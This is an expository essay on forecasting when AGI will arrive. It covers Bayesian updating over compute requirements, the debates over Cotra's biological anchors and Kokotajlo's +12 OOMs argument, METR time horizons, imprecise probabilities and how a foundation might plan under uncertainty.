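By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of any requirement is proportional to its old probability times the chance of seeing the evidence if that requirement were the true one. Cutting off the bottom of the range and rescaling the rest is a special case of this rule. It is correct if a run that met the requirement would certainly have succeeded and the evidence is equally likely under all the higher requirements.

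A run with enough compute might still have a 30% chance of failing, for example because of poor data. In that case, a failed run leaves the lowest four orders of magnitude with a 7% probability instead of zero, and the next four with 23% instead of 25%. The Direct Approach smooths its cut-off for a similar reason.

The other condition holds if the only evidence is that past runs failed, because a run that is too small always fails, however far short it falls. But people also see how well the failed models perform. Suppose today's best models are three times as likely to have the abilities they do if the requirement lies within the next four orders of magnitude as if it lies higher. Those four orders of magnitude then get 50% of the probability instead of 25%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that factor, but a forecaster who only truncates the range implicitly assumes it is one.

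The forecaster also has to measure progress relative to the methods of a fixed date. Raw training compute has grown by between three and four orders of magnitude since GPT-3 in 2020. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms, and at the 10.7-fold annual growth that Astral Codex Ten cites, it has grown by about six orders of magnitude in six years. If Christiano's range describes the requirement with 2020 methods, fourteen orders of magnitude remain, and the next four get 29% of the probability. This assumes that no training run so far has produced AGI.

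### A trillion times more compute

An argument that some large amount of compute would be enough takes probability away from requirements above that amount. It is less obvious where that probability should go than when failed training runs rule out low requirements. Forecasters argued about this after reading Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), which asks what AI developers could have built if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016. A project with GPT-3's budget would then have had 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23.

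Kokotajlo described five projects. One was a brain-sized version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, trained on the 30,000 games in an online store. Another was a language model with 10^17 parameters that would split tasks into parts and pass them to copies of itself. Developers could also search through simulated brains, test engineering designs in very detailed simulations, or try to evolve intelligence in a virtual world. By Cotra's estimate, the last would have to be a million times as efficient as evolution, but Kokotajlo thought that might be feasible because developers could breed directly for intelligence.

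He put the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2020 in this scenario at 90%, and said he would have put it at 99% based on his own reasoning alone. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%, because its median is roughly 10^35 FLOP. He calculated that someone who answered 80% and otherwise agreed with her should have a median date of around 2040, about ten years earlier than hers.

He didn't expect anyone to get a trillion times more compute soon. But he inferred that if twelve more orders of magnitude would very probably be enough, six are more likely to be enough than one would otherwise think. *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* questioned this step. One reviewer compared it to a plan for making something with 10^12 dollars. Such a plan gives no reason to think that anyone could make the same thing with 10^6 dollars, and if the plan worked with less money, its author should have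 described the cheaper version.

Kokotajlo replied with an example about a bridge. Someone hears that a bridge is going up in a small town and thinks it could need anywhere from 10^2 to 10^9 tons of steel, then learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. They should spread the probability they had above that figure over the whole remaining range, rather than piling it all just below the figure. With a log-uniform prior, the chance that the bridge needs less than 10^4 tons rises from 29% to 55%.

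### Where does the freed probability go?

A reviewer answered with an example involving two coin tosses. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The probabilities of scoring 1, 2 and 3 start at 50%, 25% and 25%. You then see that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. Spreading its 25% proportionally would give 67% to a score of 1 and 33% to a score of 2. The right answer is 50% each, because the second coin is independent of the first.

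Kokotajlo pointed out that the evidence also removed half of the ways to score 1, those in which the second coin landed tails. So the forecaster still deletes and rescales, but has to do it with individual outcomes rather than scores. He suggested how AI might have the same structure. If new ideas come soon, fewer than seven more orders of magnitude are needed. If they don't, but current methods keep improving with scale, the requirement is seven to twelve. If neither happens, it is more than twelve.

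The exchange included no numbers for this, so suppose new ideas have a 30% chance of coming soon, current methods have a 40% chance of scaling, and the two are independent. The middle range then starts with a probability of 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, and the top range with 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Now suppose an argument like Kokotajlo's convinces the forecaster that current methods scale.

| Additional orders of magnitude needed | Before | After learning that methods scale | If the freed 42% spread proportionally |
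|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 | 30% | 30% | 52% |
| 7 to 12 | 28% | 70% | 48% |
| More than 12 | 42% | 0% | 0% |

The probability of needing fewer than seven orders doesn't change, because it depends only on new ideas. Before the update, that probability was 30%, made up of 12 percentage points where methods scale and 18 where they don't. The evidence removes those 18 points, along with the 42 at the top. Of the 40 points that remain, 12 are below seven orders, which is again 30%.

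In general, the odds between the low and middle ranges change by the factor

P(evidence | low range) / P(evidence | middle range).

Proportional spreading is right only when this factor is one. Here it is 0.4, because current methods scale in only 40% of the low-requirement cases, compared with all of the middle-range cases.

Kokotajlo thought this made a fair amount of sense, but he didn't accept that "current methods scale" should count as evidence only for the middle range, since methods that scale might need just one more order of magnitude. If half of the cases in which methods scale without new ideas need fewer than seven orders of magnitude, the probability of the low range starts at 44% and rises to 65% once the forecaster learns that methods scale. Proportional spreading would raise it to 76%. The reviewer who had proposed the coins similarly concluded that the right answer lies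 somewhere between rescaling and leaving the low range unadjusted. This reviewer thought most of the chance of a very low requirement came from unexpected interactions between techniques, about which Kokotajlo's scenario gave little information.

Kokotajlo also made an argument about the shape of the distribution. Someone who gives 80% to the next twelve orders of magnitude of compute but only 20% to the next six has to put 60% between seven and twelve. Even the most gradual version he could draw, with 1% on needing one order, 2% on two, 3% on three and so on, dropped sharply after twelve. He asked why anyone ignorant about AI should think eleven orders so much more likely than thirteen. One reviewer defended the drop, arguing that if a trillionfold increase failed, something fundamental would be wrong with the approach and one more order of magnitude would hardly help.

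That is a reason for the probability to fall somewhere, but putting the fall at exactly twelve orders of magnitude seems to come from the number in the title. Kokotajlo said his scenarios would have worked almost as well with ten. He also conceded that his choice to write about twelve instead of six might be evidence that six aren't enough, although he said he had other reasons for the choice.

Since then, developers have crossed most of the low range, if effective compute is the right measure. Kokotajlo thought that the first six orders of magnitude should get about as much probability as the next six, or 45% each if twelve have a 90% chance of being enough. The steep distribution he drew gives about 20% to the first six and 60% to the next six. Ruling out the first six would raise the probability of the next six to 82% for Kokotajlo and 75% for a forecaster with the steep distribution.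 The two would then be close together about the next six, although they had disagreed by about a factor of two about the first six.

### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast?

Cotra's median of about 2050 now looks too late to most forecasters. In a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander blames the rate of algorithmic progress rather than the biological anchors. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation. They also ignored the lengthening of training runs, but that was a smaller error.

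Algorithms were forecast to improve efficiency by 30% a year, which would multiply it by about 5 over six years, but the later data show 200% a year, which would multiply it by about 730. The forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of roughly 150 on algorithms alone, and the other errors added a further factor of about five. When Crox put the corrected figures into Davidson's model, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

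Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mainly on the ImageNet result that Davidson also used, but assumed slower progress than it showed because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no model can yet do. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. ImageNet was an easy case where researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, so she should have assumed faster progress than it showed.

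The corrected figure is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues for a much faster rate. A commenter objected that this result depends on including models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient training. Later models could then match them with less compute without much progress at the frontier.

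None of these corrections changes the prior over the requirement. Alexander notes that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change Cotra's result. So her error shows how wrong a forecast can be with the same prior, but it is little evidence about whether the prior was good.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects this diagnosis. It argues that averaging several estimates helps only if the method that produced them is sound, and that an anchor consisting mostly of nematode computation should have made people doubt the other estimates. It also credits much of the recent progress to letting models compute for longer before they answer. GPT-5 used at most about one order of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4, instead of the usual two. A commenter replied that this gain is limited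 because long computations soon cost more than hiring a person. Even so, the technique lowers the training compute needed for a given ability, and a prior over training compute alone can miss such a change.

David Schneider-Joseph made a more specific criticism in a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how much less efficient than the brain an AI system would be, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same result twenty years earlier or later, but her estimate was supposed to describe the compute required with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, twenty years of progress reduces the compute required by 9.5 orders of magnitude, so it matters a great deal which year's algorithms the estimate assumes.

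### How much has the absence of AGI shown?

The absence of AGI so far is weak evidence about which forecasts were right. Cotra's 2020 model gave only about a 5% chance that a transformative training run would be affordable by 2028. Another forecast might have seemed equally credible at first and given AGI a 20% chance of arriving by now. The absence of AGI was 95% likely on Cotra's forecast and 80% likely on the other, so it favours hers by a ratio of 1.19, or a quarter of a bit, where one bit doubles the odds. Her forecast's share of the credibility rises from 50% to 54%.

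This small gain goes to the forecast that most people now consider refuted. The case against that forecast is based on faster growth in effective compute and on what current models can do. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* concludes that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right, but AGI's date of arrival would be much stronger evidence than anything available yet. If one forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2036 and another gives 10%, its arrival by then would favour the first by two bits, while its absence would favour the second by only 0.6 bits.

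Even a correct prediction would be only weak evidence for the method behind it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. They used the same method as Moravec, who in 1999 changed his own prediction from 2010 to 2040.

By 2022 Cotra had also moved her own median forecast to 2040, which she attributed mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. That is a reasonable way to correct a forecast, but treating the new date as a response to evidence about AI would give it too much weight.

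### From FLOP to the length of a task

Forecasters have increasingly replaced compute with a variable they can measure on finished models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Larger training runs and better algorithms both lengthen the horizon, so a forecaster who extrapolates it doesn't need a separate estimate of algorithmic progress, the parameter that Cotra got wrong.

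The forecaster still needs a prior over the horizon that AGI requires. Suppose it lies between 1 and 100 work-years, with 2,000 hours in each, and that horizons start at 16 hours and double every four months. The time until they reach a required horizon of H hours is

4 · log₂(H/16) months.

Under a log-uniform prior, the median requirement is 10 work-years, which is 41 months away. Under a uniform prior, it is about 50 work-years, which is 50 months away. The uniform prior's median comes only nine months later, compared with almost ten years later in the standard example, where the priors are over FLOP.

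The difference is small because the range covers only two orders of magnitude, which take 27 months to cross if horizons grow eightfold a year. But ignorance alone doesn't justify so narrow a range. If the requirement could be anything from one work-week to 10,000 work-years, the medians would be 43 and 77 months away. A forecaster who moves from FLOP to time horizons can therefore worry less about the choice of prior only if they have a good reason for the range's limits.

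Astral Codex Ten argues that AGI probably doesn't need a horizon of years, because people can divide most projects into tasks that take less than a year each. If the average employee leaves an AI company within a year, a series of people with short horizons can evidently do valuable work. This is plausible for many jobs, though each new employee relies on colleagues who remember what the project is for.

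The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, also sets the required horizon by judgment. According to Astral Codex Ten, its forecasters guessed that AI systems would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they could seriously speed up their own development, although the equivalent on METR's scale might be very different. The project's main milestone is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing a new version of METR's measurements and results from newer models.

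Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thinks the milestone requires from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, that brings the milestone forward by only about six months. The same change would matter far more if horizons grew slowly, just as an error in the compute requirement shifts the forecast by more years once compute growth slows.

Other assumptions can matter more than the choice of prior. A comment under the LessWrong version of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolates the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, doubling it every 125 days, and reaches one-month tasks in February 2029. At a 50% success rate, starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, a similar doubling time gives a work-month by about spring 2027. Requiring the higher success rate therefore delays the forecast by more than a year and a half, about twice the gap between the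 uniform and log-uniform priors.

New measurements can also move forecasts in opposite directions within months. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. A few months later, Kokotajlo updated in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project's forecasters said that another year of data should, on average, make their forecast more certain, but that signs of slower progress might make it less certain by spreading the probability over more distant years. A log-uniform prior with a fixed upper limit can't become less certain in this way when compute grows steadily, because each failed run leaves fewer possible years.

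METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so the best models can now complete most of the tasks METR has. A requirement of 1 to 100 work-years is between 125 and 12,500 times the longest horizon that METR can measure reliably. To check the trend at even the bottom of that range, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person a year.

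## What can one believe if no prior is privileged?

Evidence about AGI arrives slowly, so a forecaster's starting point still matters a lot. In the standard example, the six priors give probabilities of AGI within ten years that range from 1 in 10 million to 74%. Someone who thinks none of them is the right way to express ignorance can state a personal judgement, average the priors, hold all of them at once, or stop representing ignorance as a probability.

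### Stating a judgement

Subjective Bayesians treat a probability as one person's degree of belief and ask only that the person's beliefs be consistent with each other and respond to evidence, so they don't look for an ignorance prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) links this view with Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey, and with William James's argument that people may believe what they like as long as it is consistent with the evidence. A forecaster could simply say that, given what they know about neural networks, their median estimate of the compute needed for advanced AI is 10^32 FLOP.

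The estimate of a forecaster who has rejected the biological anchors may still depend on them, because most people who think about AI timelines have seen Cotra's figures. If the forecaster's median is near 10^34 FLOP, it is hard to tell whether they reached it by thinking about machine learning or by remembering her report.

The forecaster can partly check this by asking how their median would change if they heard that Cotra's evolution anchor was 10^45 FLOP rather than 10^41. If it would rise by two orders of magnitude, the anchor is still affecting the forecast, and at fivefold annual growth that rise delays the date by almost three years. They could also ask someone who understands machine learning but hasn't read the forecasts for an estimate. These checks make a judgement more trustworthy, but they don't rule out much. Someone with a uniform prior over FLOP could pass both and still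 be 90% sure that AGI takes more than 10^40 FLOP.

### Averaging the priors

The equal-weight average of the six priors is 31.5%, but it depends on which priors are included. Without the uniform priors over FLOP and parameters, it is 47%. If we keep all six and add uniform priors over the square, cube root and fourth root of FLOP, it falls to 21%.

Averaging over a whole family of priors, instead of an arbitrary list, still requires us to decide how much weight each prior gets. An even spread over R^a gives a ten-year probability of 1/(1 + 10^(7a)). If a runs from 0.01 to 1, the average is about 4% when every value of a gets equal weight and 19% when every order of magnitude of a does. If a runs from −1 to 1 and every value gets equal weight, the average is 50%. Averaging therefore doesn't avoid the choice between an even spread over a quantity and an even spread over its logarithm, because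 we have to make the same choice for a.

A defender could use evidence to determine the weights, as Davidson did with his hyperprior. That works only if the priors make different predictions. In the standard example, all six priors put the requirement above 10^27 FLOP, so no training run up to the end of 2026 distinguishes between them. Even if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the relative weight of any two priors will have changed by a factor of at most 1.7.

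Averaging forecasts can also introduce a connection between events that every forecaster considers independent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one forecaster gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, and another gives each 2/3. Both think the events are independent, so they give both happening probabilities of 1/9 and 4/9. The averages are 1/2 for each event and 5/18 for both, which is more than the 1/4 that independence would imply. Under the averaged forecast, each event is therefore evidence for the other.

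This is a defect if the average is supposed to represent what two people agree on. It makes sense if one person doesn't know which forecaster to trust, because seeing the first event is a reason to trust the second forecaster more. But that person needs a reason for the weights they start with.

### Holding a set of priors

The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce instead defend representing belief by a set of probability distributions. The person updates each distribution on the evidence by Bayes' theorem and reports the range of the resulting probabilities.

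A range is attractive mainly because it shows how much evidence supports a belief. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and someone who knows nothing about a coin might both say the chance of heads is 50%. With sets of probabilities, the first person can still say 50%, while the second can give the whole range from 0% to 100%. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga quotes Joyce's claim that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", but rejects it.

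Sets of priors also seem to solve the problem of parameterization. The philosopher Jake Chandler argued in 2014 that someone who suspends judgement about a quantity should treat equal intervals of it alike, and should also suspend judgement about any other description of the same quantity. No single prior meets both requirements, but the set of all priors does, because it favours no interval under any description of the quantity.

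However, that set never learns anything, a problem that philosophers call inertia. Consider just the priors that are even over R^a, for every a except zero. Depending on a, their ten-year probabilities fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Now suppose that every run up to 10^30 FLOP fails. The probability for each prior becomes

(10^(34a) − 10^(30a))/(10^(41a) − 10^(30a)).

The updated probability is still close to 0 when a is large and positive, and close to 1 when a is large and negative, so the evidence leaves the range at 0% to 100%. Good news about AI wouldn't narrow it either, because for any finite amount of evidence, the set contains priors extreme enough to still give probabilities near 0% or 100% after updating.

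We can learn from evidence with a smaller set of priors, but only slowly. With the six priors, the same failures lower the top of the range from 74% to 55% and leave the bottom at about 1 in 10 million. If we then found evidence a thousand times as likely under a requirement below 10^34 FLOP as under one above it, the bottom of the range would rise only to about 1 in 10,000.

The usual remedy is to exclude the priors that evidence changes least. One way is to fix the total number of Davidson's virtual successes and failures and let only the split between them vary. After 70 years without AGI, a total of 2, as in Laplace's rule, gives a chance of success in the next year of between 0% and 2.8%. A total of 300, as in Davidson's central case, gives a range of 0% to 81%. Evidence can therefore narrow the range once the total is fixed, but ignorance doesn't determine the total any more than it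 determined the original prior.

### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White raised another problem in 2010, using a coin that everyone knows is fair. In a version about AI, a friend knows whether AGI requires less than 10^34 FLOP. The friend paints over both sides of the coin, then writes the true answer, "less" or "more", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. You toss the coin, and it lands with "less" facing up.

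If the coin landed heads, "less" is true, and if it landed tails, "less" is false, so you have to give heads and "less" the same probability. Before the toss, you gave heads exactly 50% and "less" a range of 0% to 100%. After you update each prior in the set, your probability for heads also ranges from 0% to 100%, which philosophers call dilation. The same happens if the coin lands with "more" facing up.

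So you know before the toss that you will soon give up your 50% for heads, whatever you see. This seems to violate van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says roughly that if you know what you will rationally believe tomorrow, you should believe it today. White thought that the painted word is no evidence of how the coin landed, so heads should stay at 50%. But then the probability of "less" must also be 50%, so the original range was a mistake.

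Joyce accepted the dilation and denied that it was irrational. A member of the set that gives "less" a 90% probability will give heads 90% if "less" is showing and 10% if "more" is showing. These average to 50%, so that member is consistent. The range of probabilities for heads is the same after either result, but the members move in opposite directions in the two cases, so the two states of belief are different. Topey isn't satisfied by this. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, he argues that defenders of the standard account of imprecise credences must either find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept precise probabilities in White's case.

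White's conclusion leads to an absurd result when the unknown is a compute requirement. The friend could use 10^30 or 10^40 FLOP as the dividing line instead. If the argument forces a 50% probability each time, no probability is left for requirements between those two values. Joyce's reply is therefore enough to defend sets of priors against the charge of inconsistency, though they remain awkward to use. Someone who would pay 40 cents before the toss for a bet that pays a dollar on heads may refuse the same bet after seeing either word.

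Elga's argument for precise probabilities also uses bets. Suppose one bet loses $10 if AGI requires less than 10^34 FLOP and wins $15 otherwise, while a second bet reverses these payoffs. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But someone whose probability ranges from 0% to 100% could reject both bets if they consider each separately. A defender of imprecise probabilities can tell this person to plan for the two bets together, which helps when they know the second bet is coming.

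### When ignorance isn't a probability

Norton, who objected to the argument from units, thinks probabilities are the wrong way to represent complete ignorance. Suppose someone has no idea whether the requirement is low, medium or high. They have no more reason to believe "low or medium" than to believe "low" or "medium" alone, so all three claims should get the same value. If that value were a probability p, p would have to equal p + p, which is true only if p is 0. The same argument gives "high" a probability of 0, but the probabilities of low, medium and high have to add up to 1. Norton concludes that ignorance is a separate state, in which every claim that is neither certain nor impossible gets the same value and the values don't add up as probabilities do.

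This avoids the problems of parameterization, because redescribing the requirement changes nothing. But it gives no guidance on what to do, or on how a little evidence should turn ignorance into opinion. On Norton's view, probabilities are appropriate where facts support them, as they do for a coin known to be fair. A forecaster might then have probabilities for how fast compute will grow, because there are records of past growth, but none for how much compute AGI needs, and therefore none for when AGI will arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people hope sets of priors could supply the logic Norton wants, and that he is sceptical. The set of all priors does give "low", "medium" and "low or medium" the same range, but it doesn't explain how to learn from evidence either.

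*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a less extreme conclusion while still assuming ideal Bayesian reasoning. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value, given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid striking Earth is canonical even if nobody has seen such a strike, because everyone uses the same orbital mechanics and new observations bring their estimates closer together. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is not canonical, because people disagree about the mechanism itself. If a pessimistic theory and an optimistic one predict the history of AI so far equally well, that history doesn't change their relative odds.

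Averaging over many theories doesn't help, according to the post, because the weights depend on the language used to state the theories. A common rule halves a theory's prior probability for each additional bit in its shortest description. An idea that is basic in one language might take a long explanation in another, so switching languages can shift most of the weight from one group of theories to another. The number of bits needed to translate between the two languages limits this shift, so the post doesn't conclude that any probability is as good as any other.

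More evidence can even increase disagreement. The post gives the example of a new model that finds many unknown security flaws. One person concludes that capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them and becomes more worried, while another expects the warning to lead to regulation and becomes less worried. The post recommends that opponents agree in advance on an observable precursor and on which way it should move their estimates.

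A commenter objected that there is already an enormous amount of evidence about algorithms, politics and economics, from which an ideal reasoner would learn a great deal. The author replied that evidence counts only if it discriminates between theories, however much of it there is. I think the commenter's case is stronger for the date of AGI than for catastrophe. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2060 should disagree about how much work AI systems will be doing by 2028, so they could agree on a precursor that would help distinguish their views. The author's point holds almost exactly for the six priors over compute, because they concern only where the threshold lies and imply nothing about the models below it.

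### Do decisions reveal a probability anyway?

People who refuse to state a probability still have to act, and critics argue that their actions reveal one. In a LessWrong discussion of Bertrand's paradox, a commenter imagined observers whom AI couldn't harm. They could take a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. The commenter argued that refusing would be absurd and that anyone who accepts has an implied probability.

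That is true, but the bet reveals very little, because accepting it makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of survival is above about 1 in 100 billion. The other person in the discussion replied that they would be reluctant to bet at close to even odds and more willing as the odds became more extreme, as someone with a range of probabilities might be.

Joyce also objects that a choice doesn't always show what a person prefers, since people sometimes have to choose before they have made up their minds. We can sometimes detect this by slightly improving one option. If someone is indifferent between two jobs, an extra dollar of pay for one of the jobs should settle the choice, so a person who still can't choose was undecided rather than indifferent. A decision therefore shows that someone acted as if a probability was above or below some threshold, not that they had a precise figure in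 mind.

### Toby Ord's broad timelines

In his 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gives his own distribution for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval is from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord's forecast is wide enough to look like an ignorance prior, but he bases it on the lasting disagreement among experts, not on spreading probability evenly over some quantity. He argues that anyone with a narrow forecast must think their peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly than they do, although this should be true about half the time. Many of those peers also have wide forecasts. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval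 ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to combine the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expected advanced AI to take much longer. This is averaging again, so the result still depends on whose forecasts are included. Averaging these forecasts is better than averaging six mathematical functions, because each forecast reflects years of thinking about AI. But someone who rejects biological anchors may object to including Cotra, who developed that approach.

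Ord then asks how people should plan if the date is this uncertain. He warns officials against picking whichever plausible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to shrink, since it probably won't until it is too late to do much. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for AI arriving early. People who already work on AI risk may make the opposite mistake and neglect projects that take many years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

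Ord's own example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Under the six priors in the standard example, it would keep between 53% and nearly 100%. Other considerations also favour immediate work, including that fewer people are doing it now than will be later. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for all this.

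### Does early work matter more?

A reader of Ord's essay accepted wide forecasts but still thought most people should concentrate on short timelines. The reader argued that work has more leverage if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and planning is easier for a world much like today's. Work aimed at an early arrival also tends to remain useful if AI comes later, while the reverse is less often true. The reader saw a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and didn't think that deferring to other experts changed that estimate much.

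Suppose each project is useful only if AI arrives when its planners expected. If the probability that AI arrives in the next five years is one in five, as Ord estimates, work aimed at that period needs four times the leverage of work aimed at later dates to be equally valuable. If the probability is 50%, it needs the same leverage. So part of this disagreement about strategy comes from disagreement about when AI will arrive.

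Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, also disputes the claim about leverage. More time lets people accumulate money, train researchers and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and a decade of such growth would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9.3. But if AI arrives later, governments and other funders are more likely to have dealt with the danger without that community's help.

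The note compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date, mainly because a rapid transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Someone preparing for 2027 would therefore have more impact only if they reduced the risk of takeover by at least 30% to 50% more than they could by preparing for 2035. The note says it is plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this, but that funders probably have more leverage with the later date. For work on improving the future in other ways, it favours preparing for dates more than ten years away.

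These figures are guesses, but the argument shows that "work on short timelines" is poor advice to give everyone. A researcher who could start tomorrow and a foundation with money to invest might reasonably choose differently even if they agreed on the timelines.

### Two decisions

Suppose a foundation is considering two projects that cost $10 million each. One is a ten-year training programme that will produce $50 million in benefits if it finishes before AGI arrives and nothing otherwise. The other is an emergency plan that will prevent $50 million in losses if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 and do nothing otherwise. If P is the ten-year probability, the programme's expected benefit is $50 million × (1 − P) and the plan's is $50 million × P.

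| Variable that gets an even spread | Expected benefit of the training programme | Expected benefit of the emergency plan |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | $50 million | $5 |
| Model parameters | $50 million | $16,000 |
| Years | $45 million | $5 million |
| Logarithm of FLOP | $25 million | $25 million |
| Logarithm of the exponent | $22 million | $28 million |
| Logarithm of the orders of magnitude still to go | $13 million | $37 million |

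The training programme is worth its cost under all six priors in the table, so the foundation can fund it without choosing between them. It would be a bad investment only if P were above 80%. A prior that is uniform over the number of AGIs one could train with 10^41 FLOP does put P that high, so the case for funding doesn't hold under every possible prior.

The emergency plan is worth its cost only if P is above 20%, and only three of the six priors put it there. A foundation that averaged the priors would get 31.5% and pay for the plan. One that kept all six as a set would need another rule. A cautious rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost under the prior least favourable to it. That cost is $37 million without the plan and $10 million, the price of the plan, with it, so the foundation would pay. If the plan produced a $50 million gain instead of preventing a loss, the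 foundation would reject it under the same rule, because doing nothing would then cost nothing.
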